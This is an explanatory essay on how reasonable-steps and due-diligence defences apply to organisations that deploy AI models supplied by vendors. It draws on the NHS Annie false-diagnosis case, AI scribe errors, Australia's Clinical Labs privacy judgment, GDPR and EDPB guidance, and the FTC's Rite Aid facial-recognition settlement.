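# What reasonable-steps defences will require from vendors of opaque AI models

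## Reasonable-steps defences and the companies that need them

A reasonable-steps defence lets an organisation avoid or reduce legal liability for harm by showing that it took the precautions a reasonable organisation in the same position would have taken. Some statutes instead impose a duty to "take reasonable steps", which the organisation breaches only if its precautions fell short. Judges have long applied such tests to matters like food hygiene and workplace safety, where the organisation could inspect its own premises. A deployer, an organisation that uses an AI model from another company, answers to the people the model affects but often cannot inspect the model. The vendor, the company that supplied the model or a product containing it, has most of the knowledge about the model.

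A healthy London man in his mid-twenties received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, though he did not have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the likely cause to his medical record. His GP practice used Annie, an Anima Health tool that drafts summaries of incoming documents for staff to review. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but Annie's summary listed chest pain, "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", type 2 diabetes and a set of medicines with doses. It also gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, Health City. Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the National Health Service (NHS), called this a one-off human error. He said a member of staff had spotted the mistake, then got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. Another NHS employee told Nolan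 that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

Both explanations can be true, but the fault lies in a different place under each. If a distracted reviewer caused the error, the practice needs to show that it trained its reviewers and gave them enough time. If a summary that wrong should never have reached a reviewer, the practice needs to show why it trusted the tool, which requires evidence from Anima.

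Other products make similar errors. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) describes cases that Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, collected about AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. One scribe dropped the word "null" from "null demyelination", which led a patient to believe, wrongly, that they had the kind of nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. Another replaced a drug with one of a similar name. Patients' complaints prompted the research, according to Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), so the cases reveal little about how often such errors occur. But many clinics face the risk. The English health service uses 27 different scribes, and more than 40% of Australian doctors use one, according to a Digital Rights Watch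 report described in Cullen's *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* (2026).

### What each company in the supply chain can see

Several companies help produce a tool like Annie, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of each role. Data providers such as Scale AI and Mercor supply and label the data a model learns from. They know where the data came from and how their workers labelled it, and they control its quality, but they may never learn what anyone builds with it.

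A foundation model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains a general-purpose model that other companies build products on. The developer sees the training data and its own test results, and it decides when to change the model or withdraw a version. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that these developers know their models' limits and common failures but do not know how customers will use the models.

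The next company is the application developer, which for the London practice was Anima. It picks the model, writes the model's instructions and designs the screen on which staff check the result. That design partly determines whether a distracted reviewer can file an uncorrected draft. Reed and colleagues note that application developers are often smaller and less technically able than foundation model developers, though they adapt the model to the setting where harm happens. On its *Trust Centre*, a web page for customers, Anima now lists Microsoft's Azure cloud service as the AI supplier for its document product, which suggests that it buys the model from outside. Anima does not name the model there, and the current list does not establish which supplier it used when the false record appeared. On the same page, Anima makes the user solely responsible for all clinical decisions.

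The deployer is at the end of the chain, next to the people affected. The practice holds the original hospital letters, so it can compare a summary with its source. It also chooses whether to buy the tool, who reviews the output and how long reviewers get. But it may see nothing of the model itself. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, visited a US emergency call centre that had bought a tool for translating text messages to 911. The software company advertised that it used Microsoft Azure for the translation. Staff said that Microsoft gave no access to the model or its training data, and the software company had given them no evaluation data either. After repeated attempts to find out, the researchers were still not certain what kind of model ran the service.

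Real chains are messier than this sequence. The OECD (2026), in its voluntary *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, expects input suppliers, developers and users to carry out checks, and warns that one company may belong to several of these groups. A deployer also cannot reconstruct its own chain from public sources. Cen and colleagues gathered more than 13,000 public documents and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations, but private deals do not appear in such documents.

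### Five legal forms

The kind of claim the practice faces determines how much its precautions would count. Most claims take one of five forms, which differ mainly in who has to prove what.

Australia's Privacy Act 1988 makes taking reasonable steps a duty. A clinic, for example, must take reasonable steps to keep the patient information it uses accurate and secure. In 2025 the Federal Court penalised the pathology company Australian Clinical Labs under the security duty. The regulator has to prove that an organisation's steps fell short. If a clinic files its scribe's notes unread, the regulator must show that a reasonable clinic would have read them. In Europe, by contrast, Article 5(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data to demonstrate that it complied, as Reed and colleagues explain.

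A statutory due-diligence defence applies to offences that need no proof of fault. Under the UK's Food Safety Act 1990, a prosecutor need only show that a grocer sold a cake with a false label, even if an AI tool wrote the label. The grocer escapes conviction if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence.

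UK corporate criminal law has similar defences. The Bribery Act 2010 offers a defence of "adequate procedures", and the newer offence of failing to prevent fraud, which applies to large organisations, has a defence of reasonable procedures. The prosecutor must prove that someone associated with the company, such as an employee or agent, committed the bribery or fraud for its benefit. The company must then prove that it already had proper prevention procedures in place. If a lender's sales agent used a chatbot to send borrowers statements that the agent knew were false, the lender would have to show that it had reasonable controls over how agents use the chatbot. A chatbot that misled borrowers by accident would not trigger the offence, because the prosecutor must prove that a person acted dishonestly.

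In ordinary negligence, the injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in its position, and thereby caused the damage. A patient who takes the wrong drug because a doctor signed an AI scribe's note without reading it would bring this kind of claim. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, reports that scribes' mistakes are hard to detect and could lead to medical errors and lawsuits. In January 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, consulted on a legal statement on AI harms that addresses how English law handles such claims.

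Under strict liability, a defendant cannot avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable steps. The claimant needs to prove only the harm, its cause and whatever else the rule requires, typically a defect in a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a patient injured by faulty dosing software can recover damages from its manufacturer even if the manufacturer tested it carefully, unless one of a few narrow defences applies. Strict liability falls mostly on vendors, because a deployer seldom counts as the manufacturer.

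The burden of proof matters most when nobody can explain why a model produced a particular output. In a negligence claim or a case under the Australian Privacy Act, the lack of an explanation disadvantages whoever brings the case. It disadvantages the company when its defence rests on due diligence or its procedures, because the company then has to prove its care with whatever evidence it holds.

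The forms are also less distinct in practice. Reed and colleagues argue that duties which look absolute, such as those in the GDPR, become less strict once regulators publish guidance and are lenient with organisations that follow it. They call the resulting standard "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but falls short of a guarantee.

### Secrecy and lack of understanding

A model can be opaque to its deployer because the vendor withholds what it knows, or because nobody knows. The 911 centre's missing evaluation data may be an example of withholding. If Microsoft or the software company has results for each language, it could share them with the centre. Reed and colleagues think commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason that knowledge of risks isn't passed down the chain.

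Disclosure does not help with the other kind of opacity. The London practice could have had every number inside the model and still not have learned why tonsillitis became angina. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) observes that many developers, as well as end-users, do not understand how AI systems generate their outputs. Asking the model does not help either, because, according to Reed and colleagues, a language model will give a plausible account of its reasoning that is not necessarily true. They add that some risks arise only when one company's technology is combined with another's, and may stay hidden until the deployer uses the system.

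The right precautions depend on why the model is opaque. If the vendor is withholding information, a reasonable deployer asks for it, and if the vendor refuses, the deployer can bargain, try a competitor or decide not to buy. If nobody can explain the model, the deployer needs precautions that work without an explanation, such as testing it on realistic cases, checking its output against the source document and keeping it away from the decisions where an error would do most damage.

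One argument that even this asks too much draws on Andrew Selbst, a legal scholar whom Reed and colleagues cite. He holds that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the AI is explainable or transparent, and negligence law does not punish people for failing to guard against the unforeseeable. The argument is persuasive about particular errors but much less so about kinds of error. Nobody could have predicted a hospital in Health City, but by 2025 it was common knowledge that language models sometimes invent facts, and a practice that buys one can plan for that.

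At least one regulator has refused to accept ignorance of how a model works as a defence. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that the problem was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument, reasoning that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it.

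### What belongs in the file

Deployers can gather much of the evidence themselves. The law firm Farrer & Co writes in *Liability for AI in the supply chain* (2025) that a deployer should expect to be asked whether it tested the tool before use, looked critically at the outputs afterwards, trained its staff and reviewed the system as it aged. None of that requires access to the model. In a single visit to the 911 centre, Court and colleagues found two limitations by having an Arabic speaker and a Nepali speaker try sending texts. The tool handled only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, while most of the local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters.

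Testing helps a defence only if the buyer acts on the results. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the province's procurement agency gave every bidding AI scribe vendor the same two simulated consultations. Of the 20 vendors it later approved, 12 produced notes with a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine produced notes with invented content. The agency had allotted 4% of the marks to accuracy and 30% to the vendor's presence in Ontario. A deployer that had those results and then used the notes without anyone reading them would struggle to call its precautions reasonable, because its files would show that it knew about the errors.

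Other evidence has to come from the vendor, because only the vendor can state which model is running this month, what changed in the last update, what other customers have reported and how it ran its own tests. A regulator's assessment could partly make up for missing information, but the clinic may not have one. Under guidance the UK's medicines regulator published in August 2026, software that only transcribes speech is not a medical device. The Next Web points out that a vendor can avoid the regulatory process by marketing its scribe as transcription-only software.

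Anima offers its customers clinical safety reports, hazard logs and a partly completed template for the data protection impact assessment, which the practice must finish itself. Whether these documents would persuade a judge or a regulator depends on what they prove and on whether anyone other than Anima can check them. Any deployer therefore needs to work out which records it must keep and which of those only the vendor can supply.

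## Privacy law: when relying on a supplier is not enough

In October 2025, Australia's Federal Court penalised the pathology company Australian Clinical Labs (ACL), partly because ACL had relied on an outside firm's limited investigation of a cyberattack. The case did not involve AI, but it is one of the clearest rulings on how far a company can rely on a supplier, and the same Privacy Act duties apply to a clinic that uses an AI scribe.

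### The attack on Medlab

On 19 December 2021 ACL bought the assets of a smaller pathology business, Medlab, whose systems held health, contact and payment details for more than 223,000 people. Justice Halley (2025), in *Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)*, listed weaknesses in the systems' security: antivirus software that missed certain malicious files, weak authentication, no file encryption, firewalls that deleted their logs after an hour, and a server running a version of Windows that Microsoft had stopped supporting. ACL had not identified the relevant weaknesses before the purchase.

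By 25 February 2022 a criminal group called Quantum had broken in and left a ransom note threatening to post the data within 48 hours. ACL put Medlab's IT team leader in charge, though she had no training in responding to cyberattacks. It also called in StickmanCyber, a security firm it had used for a year. That night StickmanCyber told ACL that the threat was "merely a scare tactic" and suggested preparing a statement that no data had been lost. It stopped looking for signs of theft on 1 March and reported its findings the next day, after 44.5 hours of work.

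On that advice, ACL decided by 21 March that it had no breach to report. Four days later the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, warned ACL that Medlab might be the victim of a ransomware attack. ACL replied that it did not believe any data had left the network. By 16 June, 86 gigabytes of Medlab's data had appeared on the dark web, and ACL notified the privacy regulator on 10 July.

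The court ordered ACL to pay A$5.8 million, the first civil penalty under the Privacy Act. Of this, A$4.2 million was for failing to protect the information, A$800,000 for failing to assess the suspected breach properly, and A$800,000 for notifying the regulator late.

### Six principles from company law

The largest part of the penalty concerned Australian Privacy Principle (APP) 11.1(b), which requires an organisation to take "such steps as are reasonable in the circumstances" to protect personal information. No court had interpreted it before. Halley held that the standard is objective and that judges should read "circumstances" broadly. They could include the sensitivity of the information, the harm its exposure could cause, the organisation's size and sophistication, the cyber threats it faces, and any previous threats or attacks against it. On this approach, a hospital group with its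 own IT department has to do more than a clinic with two doctors, even if their records are equally sensitive.

To work out what counts as enough, Halley took six principles from cases under the Corporations Act, which contains similar duties. Several help defendants. An organisation doesn't have to find the best possible steps or take every reasonable one, as long as the steps it did take were reasonable as a whole. That is more forgiving than the UK food-safety defence, which requires all reasonable precautions. The duty also varies with the complexity of the business and its procedures, a principle from a case about directors who had relied on their advisers.

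The remaining principles make it harder to rely on a supplier. An organisation cannot discharge its duty merely by delegating it. A court considers the whole framework of systems, policies and procedures, so a well-drafted vendor contract may not make up for untrained staff. The test is what a reasonable person in the organisation's position would have done, whatever the organisation believed. A deployer therefore needs to have done some checking of its own, though it need not prove that it bought the best AI scribe on the market.

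ACL fell short for seven reasons taken together, including its size, the sensitivity of the records, the known threat and its delay in finding Medlab's weaknesses. The seventh reason was its "overreliance" on outside providers, together with its lack of adequate procedures for detecting and responding to incidents itself. Its written instructions for responding to an attack recommended steps for technologies that Medlab did not use, and the team leader had not seen them before. ACL's fault was having too little capacity of its own to notice when the outside help was inadequate, rather than hiring StickmanCyber.

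The law firm MinterEllison's *Landmark decision* concludes from the case that companies cannot avoid liability merely by relying on third-party providers. That is a fair reading, although Halley did not decide whether over-reliance would have been enough without the other six reasons.

### Three computers out of 127

Halley examined StickmanCyber's work more closely when considering a different duty. An organisation that has grounds to suspect a serious data breach must carry out "a reasonable and expeditious assessment" of whether one has occurred. Halley found that by 2 March 2022 ACL knew enough to suspect a breach, even though StickmanCyber had advised otherwise. ACL's only defence was StickmanCyber's review, so Halley had to assess the quality of that review.

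The review was inadequate in four ways. Quantum had hit at least 127 computers with ransomware, and StickmanCyber monitored only three of them. It did not look into Quantum's usual methods, which might have shown whether the group was likely to have stolen data. It used only one firewall log, which it opened about four hours after the ransom demand was first downloaded. Medlab's firewalls kept just one hour of activity, so the log probably no longer covered the period that mattered. Finally, it made only a limited check for hidden connections that would let Quantum stay in the network.

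StickmanCyber's shortcomings became ACL's responsibility because ACL knew how limited the review was. Halley concluded that it was therefore unreasonable for ACL to rely solely on the review and StickmanCyber's advice in deciding that the threat was contained and that nothing suggested a theft. This conclusion depends on both ACL's knowledge and its lack of other evidence. The result might have been different if ACL had had good grounds to think that StickmanCyber had checked every machine, or if ACL had examined more of them itself.

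### Applying the reasoning to a vendor's test

Applying this reasoning to a vendor's test results is an inference, because Halley was not writing about AI. It is a fairly natural inference, since a deployer can also receive a specialist's technical report, know what it leaves out, and act on it anyway.

Suppose a Melbourne clinic buys an AI scribe. The vendor reports testing it on 200 consultations in English, each with one doctor and one patient. Many of the clinic's patients speak Vietnamese and use an interpreter. The practice manager reads the vendor's report and switches the scribe on for everyone. If the scribe then confuses the interpreter's questions with the patient's answers and records an illness the patient doesn't have, the clinic is in much the same position as ACL. The clinic knew the test left these patients out and had no other evidence that the scribe worked for them. It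 could have tried the scribe on some interpreted consultations first, or used it only for the kind of consultation the vendor had tested.

StickmanCyber's other mistakes have equivalents too. Counting correctly transcribed words won't show a vendor whether the scribe's summaries contain invented diagnoses, just as a log of the wrong hour can't reveal a theft. Failing to test for errors already common in rival products is like investigating an attack without considering the attacker's habits.

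The comparison is weaker on the proportion tested. Checking three computers out of 127 was a poor test because data could have left through any of the others. A model test is always a sample, since nobody can try every possible consultation, and even a small sample can give a useful estimate of the error rate if it resembles the clinic's own work. A court should therefore care more about that resemblance than about the number of consultations tested.

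ACL had also seen a ransom note. A clinic choosing a product has no such warning, so a court might let it rely more on the vendor's report, at least until staff or patients start finding errors. However, StickmanCyber was investigating someone else's systems, whereas a vendor testing its own product has an interest in a good result.

Under this judgment, deployers are unlikely to protect themselves by not reading the report. Halley treated ACL's failure to find Medlab's weaknesses before the purchase as a point against it, so not knowing about problems that ordinary checks would have revealed did not help ACL.

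### An agreed case, with contested ones to come

ACL admitted the breaches, agreed the facts with the regulator and consented to the penalty. Halley still had to be independently satisfied that ACL had broken the law, but could rely on the agreed facts. ACL did not argue that its reliance on StickmanCyber had been reasonable, but another company could. The six principles are better established than their application to ACL because they come from earlier decisions.

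The A$5.8 million penalty is a poor guide to penalties in future cases. ACL had committed a separate contravention for each of the 223,000 people, so the theoretical maximum for the security failures was about A$495 billion. Halley wrote that the aggravating facts alone would suggest the penalty was "manifestly inadequate", but weighed them against ACL's cooperation, its lack of any profit from the breaches and the security improvements it had already begun. Parliament has since raised the maximum for a single serious contravention to A$50 million or more.

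Contested rulings may come from two larger data breaches. The regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), alleges that the telecoms company Optus failed to take reasonable steps to protect the information of about 9.5 million people (OAIC, *Australian Information Commissioner takes civil penalty action against Optus*). It is also suing the health insurer Medibank, and neither case has produced a ruling. An eight-week trial of customers' claims against Optus is due to start on 7 June 2027, with the regulatory cases also due that year (Sinha, 2025, *Optus class action, regulatory cases over Australian data breach to be heard*). The Medibank class action follows in October (Maguire, 2026, *Medibank data-breach trial in Australia set for October 2027*), and the same judge may hear both before deciding either.

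The OAIC can also make findings without going to court. In a separate matter, it found that Optus had breached APP 11.1 by failing to protect customers who had asked for unlisted phone numbers, according to Telecompaper's *Privacy watchdog finds Optus breached privacy obligations over White Pages*. A regulator's determination carries less authority than a judgment, so ACL's case remains the main judicial guide for now.

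### Australia's guidance for buyers of AI products

In its guidance on commercially available AI products, the OAIC tells organisations to carry out due diligence on whether a product suits its intended use. They should consider whether anyone has tested the product for that use, how people will oversee it, its privacy and security risks, and who will have access to the information that goes in and comes out. The OAIC warns against a "set and forget" approach and wants organisations to keep reviewing the product, training staff and monitoring results for as long as they use it.

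The guidance also covers errors like the false diabetes diagnosis in the London patient's record. Information about an identifiable person is personal information even if an AI system made it up, and an organisation "collects" that information when its system generates it. APP 10 then requires the organisation to take reasonable steps to ensure the information is accurate, and the OAIC expects those steps to match the higher risk that AI brings. If an Australian clinic had filed the same summary, the regulator could have asked what the clinic did to check it.

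The OAIC suggests, among other steps, a disclaimer about the system's limits. This may prompt a doctor to read a draft more carefully, but it is of little use once someone has filed a false diagnosis and the record has triggered a screening invitation.

Many of the precautions do not require knowledge of how the model works. The OAIC describes a training company that asked a chatbot for fictional workplace scenarios to use in a course at an Australian prison. One scenario was a real case about a former employee of that prison, with full names and details from ongoing court proceedings. Although the company could not have searched the chatbot's training data, it could have looked up the names before teaching the course.

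The guidance is vaguest about evidence from vendors. Reading one line in a brochure could be enough to "consider" whether a product has been tested. The ACL judgment suggests that a clinic should also find out what the test covered and address any gap that matters to its patients.

### New disclosure duties from 10 December 2026

A further duty will require Australian deployers to know more about the products they buy. OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) confirms that new transparency rules for automated decision-making begin on 10 December 2026. They apply when a decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests and an organisation has "arranged for" a computer program to use personal information to make that decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it.

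Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* explains that the organisation's privacy policy must then describe the kinds of personal information the program uses, the kinds of decisions it makes alone, and the kinds of decisions it contributes to in that direct way. The rules are not limited to AI and can apply even if a person makes the final decision, according to HopgoodGanim's *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*.

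Buying the program from a vendor does not transfer the duty to disclose. Corrs' *Automated decision-making* cites the regulator's example of a business that buys an AI hiring tool from another company and must make the disclosure itself. To do so accurately, the business needs to know which details about applicants the tool uses. If the vendor later adds a new source, such as applicants' public social media posts, the privacy policy could become wrong without anyone at the business noticing. Rountree, Bloch and colleagues (2026), in *Automated decision-making transparency*, therefore recommend overseeing vendors' automated decisions during and after procurement.

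The new duty requires much less than the explanation of an individual decision that EU law entitles people to in some cases. An employer can name the kinds of information its hiring tool uses without knowing why the tool rejected a particular applicant. Secrecy is therefore a bigger obstacle here than a lack of scientific understanding, and a vendor could remove much of that secrecy by answering a short list of questions.

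On 30 September, the regulator, the OAIC, published further material on what privacy policies must contain, in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). Its guidance isn't binding, but Rountree and colleagues point out that it indicates how the regulator will interpret the rules. The OAIC is also becoming more active in enforcing privacy law. On 3 December it announced its first infringement and compliance notices under new powers, which let it act on some breaches without first going to court (OAIC, 2026).

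### European law when the vendor handles the data

The GDPR, which UK law still largely follows, treats a vendor differently depending on what it does with personal data. A vendor that summarises letters on a medical practice's instructions is usually a "processor", while the practice is the "controller" that decides why and how to use the data. Under Article 28(1), a controller may use only processors that provide "sufficient guarantees" of appropriate technical and organisational measures. A practice that chooses a vendor without examining those guarantees can therefore breach the GDPR even if the vendor never mishandles the data.

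A patient can claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR only if there was both an infringement and damage. Whether the practice took reasonable steps can affect whether there was an infringement. For example, the accuracy principle requires "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, so a practice that had taken those steps could argue that it complied.

The defence becomes much narrower once there is an infringement. Article 82(3) exempts a company only if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The EU's Court of Justice has applied this strictly. In 2023, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, it held that a controller does not avoid liability merely because outsiders caused the damage. In 2024 it held that a German company could not avoid liability simply by blaming someone who worked under its authority.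 UK courts are not bound by those rulings, but a practice in the EU could hardly defend itself by blaming a distracted employee who saved the wrong version of a summary.

Blaming the vendor would be difficult too, because the practice chose the product and decided how staff would check its output. If the practice and the vendor are both responsible, the patient can recover the full amount from either one, and whichever pays can claim a share from the other. Good records of what the vendor promised and delivered would help the practice claim that share, even if they did not defeat the patient's claim.

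### How the vendor trained the model

Article 28 does not deal with the personal data that a developer used for its own purposes to train the model. The developer is normally a controller for that training. Ireland's privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, whether unlawful training could affect later use of the model. The EDPB concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that this depends partly on whether personal data remains in the model.

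A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. If a model meets that test and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation. If a deployer uses such a model to process its own customers' data, the fact that the model was trained unlawfully should not make that processing unlawful. A vendor's claim of anonymity is therefore valuable to a deployer, but regulators will check it case by case against the documentation.

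If personal data remains in the model and another company deploys it, regulators should examine both companies. They should consider whether the deployer carried out an "appropriate assessment" to check that the developer had not trained the model unlawfully. The EDPB gives examples of what to look at: where the data came from, whether it originated in a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. How thorough the assessment needs to be can depend on the risks that the deployed model creates for the people whose data was used to train it.

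That last detail helps many deployers. An AI scribe that only writes up the current consultation probably poses little risk to people whose web pages the developer collected. A public chatbot that answers questions about named individuals poses more, so its deployer should investigate further.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to draw up a declaration of conformity, which includes a statement that the system complies with data protection law. The EDPB says regulators may take this self-declaration into account, but that it may not be a conclusive finding of compliance. This is sensible because the declaration records the provider's own conclusion, and a regulator needs to see the facts behind it.

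Deployers also have a commercial reason to check whether the developer processed personal data lawfully. If it did not, regulators can order it to erase the unlawfully processed data, the whole training dataset or even the model, where that is proportionate. A hospital that had built its record-keeping around the model could then lose the product, even if the hospital had used it carefully.

### Can a deployer find out about training data?

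Deployers can object that the EDPB is asking for the impossible. Developers rarely reveal their full training data, and staff at the US emergency call centre had no access to any of it. The EDPB's opinion partly supports this objection, because the extra measures it says developers might take voluntarily include publishing the collection criteria, all the datasets used, model cards and annual transparency reports. A deployer may therefore have to assess facts that the developer has chosen not to publish.

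The EDPB does not require deployers to inspect the data themselves, so the objection is not decisive. Some of the information it does expect them to look for is easy to find. Several European regulators have fined Clearview AI for building a face-recognition database from photographs scraped from the web, and a shop that licensed its technology could not plausibly claim ignorance. The EDPB refers to infringements that the deployer "could not ignore", which fits public findings of this kind. In some cases the developer may also have to notify the deployer when it erases unlawfully processed data.

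It is harder to establish where the data came from. EU law now requires developers of general-purpose models to summarise their training content. The deployer can use these summaries for part of the answer and ask the vendor for the rest. The EDPB does not explain what follows if the vendor refuses. The GDPR puts the burden of proof on the controller, so a vendor's failure to answer hurts a European deployer more than an Australian one.

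For a low-risk tool, it would probably be enough to search for public findings, ask the vendor in writing and record its answer. ACL's case is only a partial guide here, because ACL could have paid someone to examine the other 124 computers, while most deployers cannot buy access to a developer's training data. But they can choose between vendors. If every vendor refuses to disclose its sources, a refusal is not much evidence either way of the deployer's care. Once a comparable vendor does disclose them, a deployer that chooses one that refuses will need a good reason.

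## Consumer and product law: checking what the supplier says

A vendor can refuse to answer a question only if the deployer asks it. Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used facial recognition from two outside vendors between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters in hundreds of stores. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, Rite Aid never asked either vendor for accuracy tests.

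### The case against Rite Aid

Rite Aid kept a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people, with images that often came from security cameras or employees' phones. The software compared customers' faces with the list and sent an alert to employees' phones when it found a match. For most people on the list, Rite Aid told employees to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

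In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that thousands of these matches were wrong. In one five-day period, a single photograph produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

The FTC brought the case under a federal ban on unfair business practices. It has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. Rite Aid's customers could hardly avoid a system that the company had told its staff not to reveal. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid acted unfairly by using the system without "reasonable measures" to prevent harm, and its complaint sets out in detail which measures were missing.

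### What Rite Aid could have done

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not consider whom a false match could hurt. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". A written assessment before launch would have answered this allegation if it had covered what happens to customers the software mistakes for thieves, and which customers it mistakes most often. Many facial recognition products made more false matches for Black and Asian people. Rite Aid's own data also contained a warning, because alerts were more likely to have low confidence scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group.

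The allegation about accuracy tests matters most to other buyers of AI. The first vendor's contract made no promises about accuracy and disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification, as many AI contracts still do. Such a clause gives a buyer more reason to test the results. Rite Aid could have asked for the vendor's false-match rates for different groups and checked whether the test photographs resembled its own. If the vendor had no results, Rite Aid could have produced some during its pilot in a few stores, for instance by having a trained reviewer compare the two photographs behind every alert and record whether they showed the same person. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never measured false matches during the pilot, and that it again sought no test results when it changed vendors, though by then it knew or should have known about the problem.

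Rite Aid had an image-quality policy but did not enforce it. The first vendor had warned that an entry in the database was "not useful" without a good photograph, and Rite Aid's own rules required even lighting and a clear view of the face. Employees regularly added dark or blurred pictures anyway. Someone with the authority to reject bad photographs would have prevented much of this. A vendor's instructions can therefore hurt a deployer's defence by showing that the deployer knew what the product needed.

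Rite Aid's policy also called for one or two hours of training, but in nearly all cases it had no record that employees had received any. The training materials mostly explained how to use the website and add people to the list. The alerts generally left out the confidence score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one. Rite Aid could have taught staff that the software makes mistakes and how to compare two faces, and it could have included the score in the alerts.

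Finally, Rite Aid did little monitoring. Employees were supposed to record the outcome of every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they left about two thirds unresolved. One photograph from a store in the Bronx produced over 1,000 alerts in about two months, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of them, and every one was a "Bad Match". Rite Aid needed to make staff record outcomes, use them to calculate a false-match rate, and delete photographs that kept producing false matches. Even without those records, it could have searched for alerts far from the store that had added the photograph, as more than 5,000 were over 100 miles away.

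None of this required knowing how either product compared faces, but the FTC did not specify in its complaint how much would have been enough. For example, a company that tested the software carefully but trained its staff badly would have to guess whether the FTC would sue.

### The settlement and the FTC's approach since

The order bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. According to the FTC's press release, the company also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. If it later uses another automated biometric system to monitor customers, it must tell people when it adds them to a database or acts against them, and investigate their complaints. The FTC told businesses that Rite Aid would need "solid proof" of accuracy before using such a system, and would have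 to shut the system down if it had reason to believe inaccuracies were contributing to a risk of harm.

The order also covers vendors' data security. An FTC order from 2010 already required Rite Aid to choose vendors capable of protecting personal information. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid carried out many of its vendor security assessments orally and kept no supporting documents, even for vendors it considered high-risk. The new order requires Rite Aid to have a security programme that covers data shared with vendors, independent assessments of that programme every two years, and an annual certificate of compliance from its chief executive.

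Rite Aid settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. According to a later FTC document, a federal judge entered the agreed order on 26 February 2024. The order binds only Rite Aid, but the complaint remains the fullest account of what the FTC then expected from a careful buyer.

The FTC's priorities have since changed. In December 2025, under new leadership, it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation. But it still objects to false claims about accuracy. Earlier in 2025 it finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when a test on general content found 53%. A vendor that invents a test result still risks an FTC case. The agency is less certain to bring another case against a careless deployer, as it did against Rite Aid.

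### Relying on a supplier's word in the UK and Australia

Section 39 of the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 provides a test for whether a company can reasonably rely on what a supplier tells it, as Rite Aid might have done if its vendors had given it impressive test results. A defendant has a defence if it shows that it "took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence" to avoid committing the offence. If its defence is that it relied on information from someone else, it must also show that the reliance was reasonable in all the circumstances. The court must consider in particular the steps the defendant took, and those it might reasonably have taken, to verify the information, and whether it had any reason to disbelieve it. The defendant normally has to notify the prosecutor at least seven clear days before the hearing and help to identify whoever supplied the information.

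Two older cases, decided under similar statutes, show how strict judges can be about verification. In *Sherratt v Gerald's the American Jewellers* (1970), a jeweller sold a "waterproof" watch that filled with water. The jeweller had relied on its wholesaler's good reputation, but the court pointed out that it could have dipped the watch in a bowl of water. In *Garrett v Boots Chemists* (1980), Boots had required its suppliers to provide pencils that met the safety rules, but had not tested any samples. The court thought a large retailer should have tested samples, although a village shop might not have to.

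An AI vendor's claim is sometimes as easy to check as the watch. Suppose a vendor tells a furniture chain that its chatbot answers 95% of questions about returns correctly. An employee could test it on 200 typical questions in a day or two. If nobody ran such a test, the chain would struggle to show that it had taken all reasonable steps. If the vendor promised that accuracy in its sales brochure but disclaimed it in the contract, the chain would also have a reason to disbelieve the brochure.

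Other claims are hard to check, just as a shopkeeper cannot judge the chemical content of a pencil by looking at it. For example, a deployer cannot easily confirm that a vendor removed medical records from its training data. Judges would probably expect the deployer to seek outside confirmation if the stakes justified the cost.

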